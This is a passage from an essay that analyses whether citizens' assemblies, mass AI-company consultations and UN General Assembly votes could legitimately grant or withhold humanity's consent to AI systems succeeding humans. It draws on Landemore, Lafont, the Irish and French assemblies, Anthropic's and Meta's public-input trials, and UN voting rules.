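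Her evidence for good judgment mostly comes from problems whose results people can check. Texas held eight deliberative polls, in which randomly selected residents discussed energy policy, and later became a leader in renewable energy. In India, open village meetings made poor households 25% more likely to receive the benefit cards they needed. These cases suggest that ordinary people bring useful knowledge and can resist lobbyists. They are weaker evidence about succession, because people disagree about what a good outcome would be.

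The premise about authorisation is the hardest to satisfy. Landemore says that if academics convene an assembly as a pilot, its members may be democratic representatives but have no right to anyone's obedience. This describes both global assemblies. A majority of the world would have to vote for the lottery before a world assembly could have binding power. The assembly would therefore need a referendum that expressly covered succession, as a world parliament would.

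The public might be able to authorise an assembly tacitly. Landemore considers this idea for volunteer movements such as France's Yellow Vest protesters, whom up to 75% of the public supported in polls. She accepts tacit authorisation only under narrow conditions, because people who have never heard of a body cannot have authorised it.

She also describes a dispute inside France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, an assembly of 150 people that began in 2019. The organisers drew a coordinating "squad" by lot from volunteers in the convention's five working groups. Some members protested that they had never authorised it, although it consisted of their own colleagues and had no power to decide anything. The organisers dissolved it at the end of that weekend. Since some members of a 150-person assembly would not defer to a group of their own colleagues, persuading billions of people to defer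 to strangers will probably be much harder.

Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz make a more modest case in *Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly* (2011). They accept the main reasons for wanting an elected world parliament, but suggest a citizens' assembly that would complement existing international institutions. Vlerick, in *Towards Global Cooperation*, adds that such an assembly would probably take a long-term view in the interest of the whole world, which governments often fail to do when they can benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing. This case is easier to defend because an assembly that only advises has to be worth listening to, but doesn't need the authority to bind anyone.

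### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks giving assemblies chosen by lot binding power would make societies less democratic. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that everyone else would have to "blindly defer" to people over whose decisions they have no control. Outsiders did not choose the members and cannot remove them. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of the book, explains that Lafont sees this "rule of the randomly selected" as bypassing the broader public. Members who persuade one another would still not have to persuade the people who must live with the result.

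Defenders of assemblies emphasise that the members resemble the public. Lafont points out that they resemble it less once they have learned about the subject and changed their minds, which is the purpose of bringing them together. Someone who did not take part cannot tell whether they would have ended up in the majority or the minority.

*Lafont* (2020), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes an earlier article in which Lafont argued that general use of such assemblies to shape policy would make the whole democratic system less legitimate. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to Christiano, she argues that a self-governing people must at a minimum not defer blindly to others, but she does not claim that citizens must decide everything personally.

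Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political, reflective and informational forms of blind deference. She also compares the idea that assembly members are "citizen-representatives" to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. The comparison is harsh but has some merit, because if an assembly of a hundred people counts as "humanity", anyone outside who disagrees with it seems to be disagreeing with humanity, even though nobody consulted them.

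Members themselves are unsure whom they represent. Landemore reports that when a questionnaire asked members of the French convention whom they spoke for, only 43 of the 123 who answered said just themselves. Others named the public as a whole, people like themselves or a cause. Some described random selection as "elections without consent", which is close to Lafont's complaint.

### What the replies concede

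Some people reply that outsiders can reasonably trust a fair process, as they trust a jury. Landemore notes that criminal juries answer to nobody but themselves, yet we accept their verdicts. But accepting a decision doesn't make it legitimate. A jury also decides a particular defendant's case under laws that other people made, and a higher court can often overturn a conviction. An assembly on succession would have no such law to apply and would decide for everyone.

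Publicity is another possible remedy. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), another Equality by Lot post, suggests pairing the assembly with an elected chamber, which would let the public examine a proposal when it reached that chamber, and even before. People outside the assembly would then defer to it less blindly, but they could stop a proposal they disliked only through the elected chamber, and no such chamber exists at the global level.

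Landemore also relies on rotation. Nobody knows in advance whom to bribe, and members leave before they can become a political class. In ancient Athens, officials also had to account for their conduct at the end of their terms, and popular courts could punish them. These safeguards protect against corruption, but they leave honest mistakes for later members to correct. That would not help if an earlier assembly had already handed control to AI systems.

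A confirming vote would answer Lafont most directly, but it would also concede the most, because the voters would then make the decision. In her reply to Lafont, Landemore argues that assemblies must be able to make ordinary laws because a whole society can vote but cannot hold one conversation. But she agrees that they should not decide "momentous issues". AI succession seems as clear an example of such an issue as any, so the lottery's leading defender and its leading critic both give us reason to deny the assembly the final decision on it.

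### Ireland and France

National governments have given assemblies different amounts of influence, and the results help show what a confirming vote adds.

| Assembly | Members | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Constitutional Convention, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians, a chair | Voters | Same-sex marriage passed with 62%; a lower minimum age for presidents lost, with 73% against |
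| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 | 99 citizens, a chair | Voters | Repeal of the constitutional ban on abortion passed with 66% |
| Irish assembly on gender equality, 2020–21 | 99 citizens, a chair | Voters | Two amendments lost in 2024, with 68% and 74% against |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 citizens | President and parliament | Parliament passed a weaker climate law |

Ireland's parliament chose the assemblies' main topics and decided which of their recommendations to put to a referendum. The Irish constitution can be amended only by referendum, so the assemblies could recommend changes on marriage and abortion that politicians had long avoided, but could not impose them.

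Irish voters did not always agree with the assemblies. The convention narrowly recommended lowering the minimum age for presidents, but nearly three quarters of voters rejected the change. If the convention had had the final say, the constitution would have changed against their wishes. Even on marriage, 79% of the convention was in favour, compared with 62% of voters. This fits Lafont's point that members may not end up thinking like the public, although the politicians in the convention may account for some of the gap. The 2024 defeats are harder to interpret because the government had changed the assembly's wording.

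President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the French convention's proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. In June 2020 the members delivered 149 proposals for cutting emissions fairly. Macron immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament later weakened many of the others. For example, members wanted to ban domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A plan to put climate protection in the constitution by referendum failed because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. The members graded the government's response to their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

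Macron raised expectations that he did not meet. But French legislators had been elected, and they had never agreed to give up their right to amend bills. Landemore reports that in January 2020 a senator was already asking the government how the convention fitted with the role of the nation's elected representatives. A global assembly with a promise from the UN secretary-general would be in a weaker position still, because he cannot make laws for any country.

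A referendum adds little if politicians can ignore the result. In Iceland, a forum of 950 people chosen largely at random helped start a constitutional reform, and 25 elected citizens wrote the text. In a 2012 referendum with 47% turnout, about two thirds of voters supported it. Parliament had called the vote advisory and did not adopt the constitution.

### The genome editing assembly

Genome editing could affect the human species as a whole, because changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to its descendants. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*, proposed a global assembly on the subject. Its 25 authors included the geneticist George Church and Curato, who later helped evaluate the 2021 climate assembly.

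The proposed assembly would have at least 100 members, balanced by nationality, culture, religion, income and other characteristics. Where possible, members would come from national forums, so they would already know something about the subject. They would meet for a week or more, hear experts and advocates, and write a report. They might start by asking whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing.

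Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues argued that scientists know what the technology can do but have no special right to decide what the public should value. Existing consultations also rely too much on campaign groups from rich countries. Even so, they did not ask for the assembly to have binding power. It would not legislate, and its report would have no standing in international law. They described the report as "a first draft of informed global public opinion", which later assemblies with different members could revise. According to Wellcome Connecting Science, a British genomics education and research programme, Dianne Nicol did not even think the assembly should aim to say whether heritable editing should be prohibited.

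Even people who had spent years defending citizens' assemblies stopped short of giving an assembly authority over human heredity. Their caution is relevant to succession, which could change the future of the species far more than decisions about heredity.

The global assembly does not seem to have met. *The Challenge of Global Deliberative Democracy*, a blog post from the pandemic, described a research centre at the University of Canberra as organising it. Five years after the proposal, Dryzek (2025) was still discussing how to design citizen deliberation in *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, using lessons from recent citizens' juries and assemblies. He now thinks random sampling does not necessarily produce a representative conversation. He recommends giving members more time to learn and bond, recruiting people with a personal stake, and including extra people with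 marginal views. These changes may well improve the discussion, but they depart from the equal chance of selection on which Landemore's case for authority depends.

### Advising, setting the question and halting

The arguments clearly support an advisory role. An assembly could tell governments what people from very different countries worry about after hearing the evidence, and its members would not need the right to be obeyed. The French experience suggests that governments should commit in advance to answer each recommendation publicly and not promise more than they can deliver.

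They also support letting an assembly prepare the question for a wider vote, as a world parliament could. The assembly's members would have less reason than campaigners to load the wording, and they could summarise the best arguments for voters. Oregon already has citizens write such summaries on a small scale. About two dozen voters study a ballot measure for five days, and the state prints their statement in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

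Whoever writes the options has considerable power over the result, so the assembly would need limits. Its rules could require every ballot to include the choices of permission, prohibition and waiting, and could allow another option to be added by a large enough petition. Lafont's objection is much weaker here, since everyone could still reject what the assembly had prepared.

A power to halt is harder to justify. It would bind companies and governments, and people might lose medical advances or income during a halt. But a later body can lift a halt, which matters especially when members are chosen by lot. Suppose 45% of humanity supports permission, opinion does not change, and members do not sway one another. A random assembly of 100 would contain a majority for permission about 13% of the time. If a new assembly voted every year, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one of the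 first ten approved it. One unrepresentative assembly with the power to permit could therefore be enough to cause succession, while the next assembly could lift a mistaken halt.

Xiyue (2026) argues in the blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are too slow and lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical emergency. In Xiyue's view, they are better suited to setting limits on emergency action in advance and reviewing afterwards whether officials respected those limits. An assembly would decide which warning signs should stop an AI project, and inspectors would decide whether those signs had appeared.

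Someone would have to grant the assembly even this power. Governments could do so by treaty, perhaps as part of an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, but then its legal force would come from the states that signed. Landemore would also require a majority of the public to approve the lottery. Without that vote, the most defensible version of the power is one to order a halt that expires after a fixed period unless a body with a stronger mandate renews it.

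## Consultations and layered votes proposed for AI

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay in Noema magazine, also proposes a way to hear from far more people than an assembly can seat. The process would start with a mass consultation run by AI companies and end with a global citizens' assembly. The companies have already tried parts of this process on a smaller scale.

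She proposes asking people what AI is for, not whether it should replace us. But anyone seeking humanity's consent to AI succession might be tempted to copy her plan, because almost no other method could reach so many people so quickly.

### Landemore's three tiers

The first tier would consult people through the chatbots they already use. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. The chatbots would ask users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the companies' models would condense the answers into a short draft constitution for AI. The draft could record regional disagreements, such as a greater emphasis on privacy in the West and on development in Africa and India.

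Next, people would discuss the draft live online, with AI systems as facilitators, and replace the parts that did not hold up. The slowest tier would be citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore wants the UN to convene it so that the companies do not control the process. She would start with in-person deliberation around the world if she were sure of having a few years, but she recommends the quick consultation because there may not be time.

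Landemore claims that the final text would have the kind of force that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and over decades it would become harder to defy. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips, though only if other governments were willing to exclude them. The Universal Declaration had an advantage because governments themselves adopted it in 1948. Landemore wants to move fast because we may not have years to act on AI, but a norm that takes decades to gain force would do little to stop a company that could build humanity's successors in five years.

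Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not be representative of humanity, and that even a billion of them would equal only about a sixth of the world's adult population. She accepts that this would limit the draft's legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. This is a good defence of a text that people can amend, but not of permission to go ahead with succession, because the people the consultation missed might never get the chance to correct it.

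The models could also distort what people told them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The values in the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. The company that owned the model would control how it turned answers into a draft, and outsiders would struggle to check this. Landemore thinks several models in dialogue would leave a better record of the arguments, although a few companies would still control them. Those companies would have a conflict of interest on succession, since some might be building the successors.

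The order of the votes is another problem, which Landemore does not discuss. National referendums would come before the global assembly, which could then change the text, so the public would not vote on the final version. Since she agrees that assemblies should not decide momentous issues, the referendums would need to come after the assembly for a decision on succession.

### Rules for a chatbot

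Landemore's evidence that mass consultation can work includes a 2023 trial. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and wanted to know what would happen if the public supplied the principles.

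*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in more detail. The 1,002 participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

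The organisers removed duplicates and statements they considered offensive, irrelevant or unworkable, which left 275. Software then divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. The score does not depend on the size of the groups, so a small group could block a statement that nearly everyone else agreed with.

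The organisers chose the cut-off without a democratic basis, so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They hoped that matching the number would make training more likely to succeed. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions. A small model trained on the result did as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less bias on nine social dimensions.

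This supports Landemore's claim that public input can improve a model. But the public did not vote on the finished constitution, and few participants can have seen most of what went into it. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, although their totals imply 38. Either figure is at most about a seventh of the number of statements that survived moderation. Anthropic has been unusually open about how many judgement calls the organisers made.

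The scoring rule would strongly affect decisions on succession. In the trial, a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty first both failed because the two groups disagreed. If one group wanted to permit succession and the other to forbid it, both proposals would fail and the constitution would contain no rule on succession, so companies could carry on as before.

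The trial did not bind Anthropic either. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model but not from the public.

### Eighty thousand interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. Claude asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It also asked whether AI had taken a step towards that vision, and how its development might go against what they valued. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

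The most common wish, at 19%, was to do better work. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable AI and human extinction. The question was open-ended, so people who raised other concerns, such as made-up citations, were not necessarily willing to accept that risk.

Results like these also depend on how analysts draw the categories. In a separate category, 21.9% worried about human autonomy, including AI that makes decisions without oversight, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. People could raise several worries, so between 22% and 29% raised autonomy, loss of control, or both. An analyst could therefore use the same interviews to report that 7% of users feared losing control to AI, or up to four times as many.

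Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents were active users who already found AI useful, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. About 23,000 respondents lived in North America and 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than three times North America's population.

### Meta's forums

The closest precedent for Landemore's live online deliberation is a forum that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held in December 2022 on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. By Meta's count, 6,488 people from 32 countries took part. The guiding question was how far platform owners are responsible for acting against such behaviour.

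Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run the forum, gives a slightly lower figure of more than 6,300. Participants met in small video groups over a weekend and put questions to competing experts. Software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet participants to speak. Everyone gave their views on 56 policy proposals before and after the discussions. A control group of similar size did the same without deliberating, which made it possible to separate the effect of the discussions from that of outside events.

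Participants seem to have judged each proposal separately rather than approving whatever they heard. Support for giving platforms access to video from private spaces rose from 59% to 71%, but support for removing spaces with repeated bullying reached only 43%.

The forum's size largely solved the problem of small samples. A random sample of 6,488 has only about a 0.2% chance of missing a group that makes up one in 1,000 people, compared with 90% for an assembly of 100. However, the forum drew its sample from social media users rather than from all of humanity, and the main gap was China. It also lasted only a weekend, much less time than either global assembly had.

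Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as "a new method for making decisions". Meta now says only that the findings "inform" its products and policies, though it credits the 2022 forum with a direct role in its decision to offer a tool that automatically detects speech and helps with muting. Its later forums have shrunk, from 1,545 participants in four countries in 2023 (on principles for AI chatbots) to 887 in five countries in 2024 (on personalised AI agents) and 503 in India and the United States in 2025 (on the uses of AI agents). Landemore wants Meta to turn the forums into a permanent institution on the scale of its billion AI users.

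Participants in these trials described their hopes and fears, or gave views on a chatbot's rules or on how a company should run its products. The organizers did not ask for authority over AI succession.

### Who convenes and who must answer

A company that consults its users can usually decide what to do with their answers. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data, published a report in 2024 with five designs for global deliberation on AI. Some of them would depend less on companies. The table follows Davies's summary in *OpenGovHub discussion*.

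| Design | Who would convene it | Where the results would go |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Probably the organisers of a summit or scientific report | Into the report or summit, partly through public delegates |
| Global assembly | An independent body, with self-organised community assemblies | Consensus reports and a cultural campaign |
| Distributed dialogue | A network of local partners | A global report, and local campaigns for change |
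| Collective intelligence | Probably whoever runs the digital platform | Industry and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | A funded expert group, working through existing forums | Probably whoever those forums already advise |

As Davies describes them, none of the five would require anyone to respond. The deliberative review comes closest, because public delegates could confront governments at a summit, but the governments could hear them out without changing anything. Landemore sees the same gap and asks governments to commit to acting on the results of her assemblies and referendums.

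Anthropic has since made a narrower promise in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), which asks the public to send in their hardest questions about AI and commits the company to reporting what it does about them. One of the sample questions is who decides the rules for AI. The company had already surveyed 52,000 Americans. Most consultations don't offer a public commitment to respond, but Anthropic chooses its own response and reports on how well it has done.

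### Altman's governance board

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus quotes Altman's reason, that if he weren't involved himself, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. An elected board would have gone further than a consultation, because voters around the world would have chosen some of the people in charge.

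By 2023 the plan no longer included voters. *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a version in which major governments and trusted international institutions would write a governing document for AI developers to follow.

OpenAI's board had a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, as Fortune (2023) noted, but the public had not elected it. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, its six members were Altman, two other co-founders and three independent directors. Four of them dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the staff rebelled and he returned within days. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands of a select few* (2023) suggested that the biggest losers might be "everyone else". The directors may have been right about humanity's interests, but the people they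 were supposed to represent had no way to support or replace them.

OpenAI has not held a worldwide election for its board, but in 2023 it paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow. Marcus contrasted the 2016 remark with OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of a safety committee that included Altman.

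### Preferences and consent

A consultation is meant to find out what people want, but people consent only by agreeing to a particular proposal when they know that their answer will count. Even if a surgeon correctly infers from a patient's questionnaire about her health goals that she would want an operation, he still has to ask her before he operates.

Suppose an AI model summarized a billion interviews and reported that humanity was happy for wise AIs to take over. The summary would have the same problem as the surgeon's inference, because each person would have talked about their own hopes and worries, but nobody would have decided that AIs should take over.

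The summary could even report a conclusion that most people reject. Suppose people support succession only if they believe both that AIs would govern better than humans and that good government matters more than self-government, and suppose humanity divides into three equal groups.

| Group | AIs would govern better | Good government matters more | Supports succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
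| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Two thirds agree with each belief, so a model that combined the majority views would indicate that humanity supports succession, even though two thirds oppose it. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. An interview about people's general values would be open to this problem, which a direct vote on succession would avoid.

Defenders of mass consultation can reply that it is meant to improve a later decision, not replace it. Most people have little chance to discuss a ballot question before they vote on it, and AI might change that. In a chapter on whether AI could bring good deliberation to the masses, Landemore gives "a qualified yes". The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* similarly argues that AI could make it cheaper for large groups to reason together while humans keep political authority.

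Noema's *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving* reports that an online platform in Taiwan has hosted deliberations on 26 national issues, and that more than 80% led to government action. That action may not have been what the participants asked for, but the record suggests that consultation can matter when a government is ready to respond. Taiwan's government also remained responsible for the decisions, and voters could remove it, whereas no world government exists to take that responsibility for global decisions.

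A consultation may also be able to show that humanity has not consented, as a large no vote in a partial referendum could. If hundreds of millions of people listed rule by AI as something the technology must never bring about, that would be strong evidence against consent, even if the sample was skewed towards people who like chatbots. A welcome from as many people would be a reason to hold a vote, but the billions who had not been asked could still say no.

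## The United Nations General Assembly: powers, votes and whom it represents

The UN General Assembly already brings together nearly all the world's governments and can vote on questions about humanity. Each of its 193 member states has one vote. It could debate AI succession this year if its members wanted to, without a world electoral roll or a lottery to choose participants. But the votes belong to governments, and the Assembly can seldom make them do anything.

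### From a draft to a resolution

A government that wanted the Assembly to take a position on succession would first ask to put the subject on the agenda. The Assembly would probably refer it to one of its six main committees, on which every member sits. Any member can submit a draft resolution. Diplomats then negotiate the wording, mostly in private, and look for co-sponsors. If a simple majority of the committee approves the draft, it goes to the full Assembly. The Assembly can also consider a draft directly, without sending it to a committee.

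The General Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, without a vote. The president asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the Assembly adopts the text. Consensus is a weaker form of agreement than a unanimous vote, because a government may let through a text it dislikes to avoid standing alone. Any member can demand a recorded vote instead.

*Chapter IV* of the United Nations Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which Article 18 says include recommendations on peace and security, the admission or expulsion of members, and the budget. A simple majority decides everything else and can also add new categories to the two-thirds list. If every member state voted, 97 states could therefore decide whether permission for succession needed 97 votes or 129.

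This choice of threshold has mattered before. In 1961 the Assembly decided that any change in who represented China was an important question, which meant it needed a two-thirds majority. In 1970 a proposal to seat the government in Beijing failed despite receiving 51 votes to 49. Beijing got the seat a year later.

Both thresholds apply only to members "present and voting", which excludes those that abstain. If 60 members abstained or stayed away, 89 votes would be a two-thirds majority.

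Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter let the Assembly discuss almost anything within the Charter's scope, but on most subjects it can only make recommendations. Its binding decisions are mainly about the UN itself, such as how much each member pays. A recommendation can still influence international law if governments come to treat it as stating a duty they already have. The International Court of Justice accepted this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but found that the Assembly's resolutions against those weapons did not establish such a duty, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

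Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that members must carry out under the United Nations Charter. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and it could presumably treat a project to build humanity's successors as a similar threat to peace. But only 15 states sit on the Council, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States can veto any such decision. China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, could each use their veto to protect their own companies. The Council's mandate to keep the peace is also a poor basis for consenting to anything on humanity's behalf.

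### How few people can make a majority

The table below shows the extreme cases, assuming that all 193 members vote. It adds up the 2025 country population estimates in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*. The world had 8.23 billion people that year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Group of states | Votes | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
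| Least populous states that make two thirds | 129 | 720 million | 9% |
| Least populous states that make a simple majority | 97 | 280 million | 3.4% |
| Least populous states that can block two thirds | 65 | 77 million | 0.9% |
| Seven most populous states | 7 | 4.2 billion | 51% |

Governments representing 9% of humanity could therefore pass a resolution by a two-thirds majority even if the governments representing nearly everyone else voted against it. The two-thirds rule protects a minority of states much more than it protects a majority of people.

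These coalitions are unlikely to form, since the 97 smallest members include Switzerland, Singapore, Laos and Eritrea, which have little in common except their size. But the number of votes for a resolution is still a poor guide to how many people live in the countries that supported it. Anyone who wanted to claim that humanity had agreed would have to count by population separately.

Richard Hudson, an American peace campaigner, proposed building such a count into the rules. Under his "Binding Triad", Assembly resolutions could become law if the states voting for them made up large majorities of the membership, of the world's population and of contributions to the UN budget. This would stop the smallest states from outvoting everyone else, although the budget test would give rich countries extra weight. It would require an amendment to the Charter, which any of the five permanent members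 of the Security Council could block. A government's vote would still count for its whole population, including everyone who disagreed with it.

### Whom a delegate speaks for

An Assembly delegate follows instructions from a government. If citizens can remove that government, the delegate speaks for them in a limited sense, although few people choose a government for its votes at the UN. V-Dem estimates that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, so even this limited claim is hard to defend for most of humanity. A delegate from a closed autocracy speaks for rulers nobody freely elected, but has the same vote as a delegate from a democracy such as Denmark.

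These governments already sign treaties that bind their people, and other countries accept this because they have to deal with whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to let a dictator's envoy negotiate a fishing agreement, but it does not give the dictator a right to consent to the end of human self-government on behalf of people he has never allowed to govern themselves.

Governments sometimes disagree about who should hold a country's seat. A committee of nine members examines delegates' credentials, and the Assembly makes the final decision. Until 1971 the government on Taiwan cast China's vote, although it had lost the mainland in 1949. The Khmer Rouge, who killed well over a million Cambodians, kept Cambodia's seat after Vietnamese troops drove them from power in 1979, and later shared it with allies. In 2021 the Taliban took Kabul and the army seized power in Myanmar. The committee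 repeatedly put off a decision on both seats, so the envoys of the fallen governments stayed. The Myanmar envoy may well represent his country's voters better than the generals would, but he has no control over what happens there.

A member can also lose its vote under Article 19 of the Charter if its unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two years. The people of a poor country could then have no vote on succession because their government had not paid.

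Elected governments may still have different priorities from their people. The consultations before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. This suggests that a vote of governments could leave out concerns that are common elsewhere. However, the other groups were companies, academics and campaigners who chose to take part, so their answers do not show what the public wanted.

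### The vote on human cloning

In March 2005 the General Assembly split in a vote on human cloning. The dispute had begun in 2001, when France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of an existing person. The Assembly set up a committee to work on the treaty.

Hardly any government wanted to allow cloned babies. But scientists also hoped to clone embryos for research and extract their stem cells, which destroys the embryos. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban this too. Belgium, Britain and others wanted it to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research.

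With neither side giving way, Iran moved in November 2003, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, to postpone the debate for two years. The Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides were no closer in 2004. They gave up on a treaty and agreed to negotiate a non-binding declaration.

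The legal committee approved the declaration on human cloning in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A supporter of a total ban could read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", and a supporter of research could read it to mean "to the extent that".

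The yes votes were 71% of those cast, which would have met a two-thirds rule, but they came from only 44% of the 191 members at the time. China and India, which had more than a third of the world's people, voted against. C-Fam, a campaign group that supported the ban, reports in *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms* that at least six absent states asked to be recorded in favour, but even with them, fewer than half the members supported it.

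C-Fam quotes a delegate who claimed "undeniable moral and political authority" for the declaration. But Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reports that opponents had argued after the committee vote that the text lacked political weight because so many states had opposed it or abstained. Britain and other countries that permitted research cloning said the declaration would not affect work already under way, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

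The declaration does not seem to have made much difference later either. In 2013 scientists in Oregon legally produced stem cells from cloned human embryos, although the United States government had campaigned for the total ban. Some governments may have cited the declaration when they passed their own laws, but it did not require them to pass any.

The failed treaty may have been the greater loss. Governments broadly agreed that nobody should clone a baby, and they could have adopted a binding ban if one side had agreed to postpone the question of cloning for research. A debate on AI succession could go the same way. Most governments would presumably want to forbid AI systems from exterminating humanity, but they might disagree about a gradual handover that left people safe and rich. If each camp insisted on settling both questions together, the Assembly might again produce an ambiguous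 text that countries were free to ignore.

### The UN's two AI bodies

In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their yearly report on existing research must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Dialogue brings governments, companies and campaigners together for up to two days a year.

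Neither body is allowed to deal with military AI. This would be a serious gap in any discussion of succession. Armed forces are among the institutions that might hand decisions to AI systems, and people could not easily take back control from AI systems that commanded an army.

The Assembly adopted the founding resolution on AI without a vote. The United States did not force a vote on it, though it had done so at the same meeting for a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which it was the only country to oppose, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

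Less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members, and the United States demanded a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of a Russian expert it accused of links to state institutions, including a bank. The other 72 members did not vote.

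The government of the country with the leading AI companies let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025 and then rejected what the resolution had created. The consensus therefore did not show that every government supported a UN role in AI, and probably the most important one did not.

The panel presented its first findings at the Dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need to govern AI until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The official summary puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states.

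The meeting's main product was an 18-page summary that its two chairs wrote and released in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas where the chairs saw views converging: AI holds promise for development, poorer countries need more capacity to build and govern it, human rights and especially children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. A supporter and an opponent of AI succession could agree with all four.

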